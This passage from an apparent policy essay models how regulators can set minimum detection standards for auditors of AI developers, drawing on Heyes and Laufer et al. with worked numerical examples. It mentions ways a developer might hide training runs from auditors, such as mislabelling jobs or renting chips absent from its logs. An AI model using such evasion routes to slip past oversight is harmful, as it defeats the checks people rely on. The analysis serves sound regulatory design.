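An auditor may pass an exam that uses tidy records and then face a developer that has made its own records confusing. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) gives examples of similar obstruction. A factory can buy the surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. One American chemical company paid for a long legal battle against aerial photography by the environmental regulator, and in 1986 the Supreme Court limited the regulator to standard cameras.

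As in the earlier disguise example, higher fines encourage obstruction, while more thorough inspections discourage it. Heyes adds that a firm can take more care at once but needs years to rebuild its plant. The benefit of a higher fine therefore fades as the firm becomes harder to inspect, while the benefit of more thorough inspections grows over time.

This supports raising the minimum over raising the penalty, although doubling either has the same effect in the simple formula. But Heyes has to assume that obstruction is less effective against a thorough inspector. That is plausible when a developer mislabels a training job, which might fool an auditor who samples the logs but not one who accounts for every chip-hour. The assumption is weaker if the developer rents chips that appear in none of its logs.

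The standard also needs a margin for obstruction. If a disguise costs 3 and reduces any auditor's detection probability by a third, an auditor with a score of 0.35 detects only 23 per cent of hidden runs, and the developer gains nearly 4 by concealment. The minimum score would have to be about 0.41 to deter this. Alternatively, the exam could use disguised runs, so that the score reflects the disguise.

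### Minimums that are too low

A weak rule can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. If the law sets a minimum only for the specialist, the first company can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

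Suppose a first company and then a specialist add safety to a product. Revenue is twice the final safety level, they split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a final level of 1, and earns 0.75. If only the specialist faces a minimum, set at 0.9, the first company adds nothing and the specialist stops at 0.9, so the rule reduces safety. If the first company must reach 0.6 and the specialist must raise the total to 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each earns 0.84. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums for both companies can benefit everyone because each can rely on the other's investment.

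This model has no auditors, but an audit standard could backfire in a similar way. Suppose half of all auditors are competent and detect concealment with probability 0.6, and the average across all auditors is 0.35, which is high enough that every developer complies. The government then sets a minimum detection probability of 0.2. If competent auditors treat this as all the law requires and cut costs until they just meet it, the average falls to 0.2 and every developer conceals. If they stay at 0.6, the average rises to 0.4 and deterrence strengthens. A minimum above 0.3 would deter concealment in both cases.

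A regulator that can't yet demand a score above 0.3 should be careful about presenting a lower figure as sufficient. It could publish scores above the minimum, or pay more for them, to give good auditors a reason to keep their scores high.

### Too few auditors

A strict exam may leave too few auditors. Suppose 30 developers need an audit each year, but qualified auditors can manage only 20. The regulator could draw the 20 at random after the training runs are over. Each developer would then have a two-thirds chance of being audited, so auditors would need a detection probability above 0.45 to keep the overall probability of detection above 0.3. Auditors at 0.6 would meet that requirement, but those who only just pass the exam at 0.35 would fall short.

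Weak auditors have a detection probability of 0.1. Letting them do the other ten audits would raise the overall detection probability only from 0.40 to 0.43, even if the regulator assigned them at random.

A shortage of qualified auditors also makes the standard harder to enforce. If only two firms qualify, they can charge high fees. Withdrawing one firm's licence might halve the number of audits, so the regulator would be tempted to overlook a failed exam.

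Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more than auditors can do encourages them to cut corners. To increase auditing capacity, they suggest training academic researchers, letting specialists without accreditation do limited technical work, and combining several organisations in one audit. They also worry that auditors, which have far less money than the developers they examine, may refuse the most dangerous cases for fear of a lawsuit they can't afford. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, drafted so that victims can still hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

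The government could also raise the minimum in stages, starting with kinds of concealment that auditors can already detect. Developers would know which kinds the standard did not yet cover, so higher penalties, better records or public inspectors would have to deter those kinds until it did.
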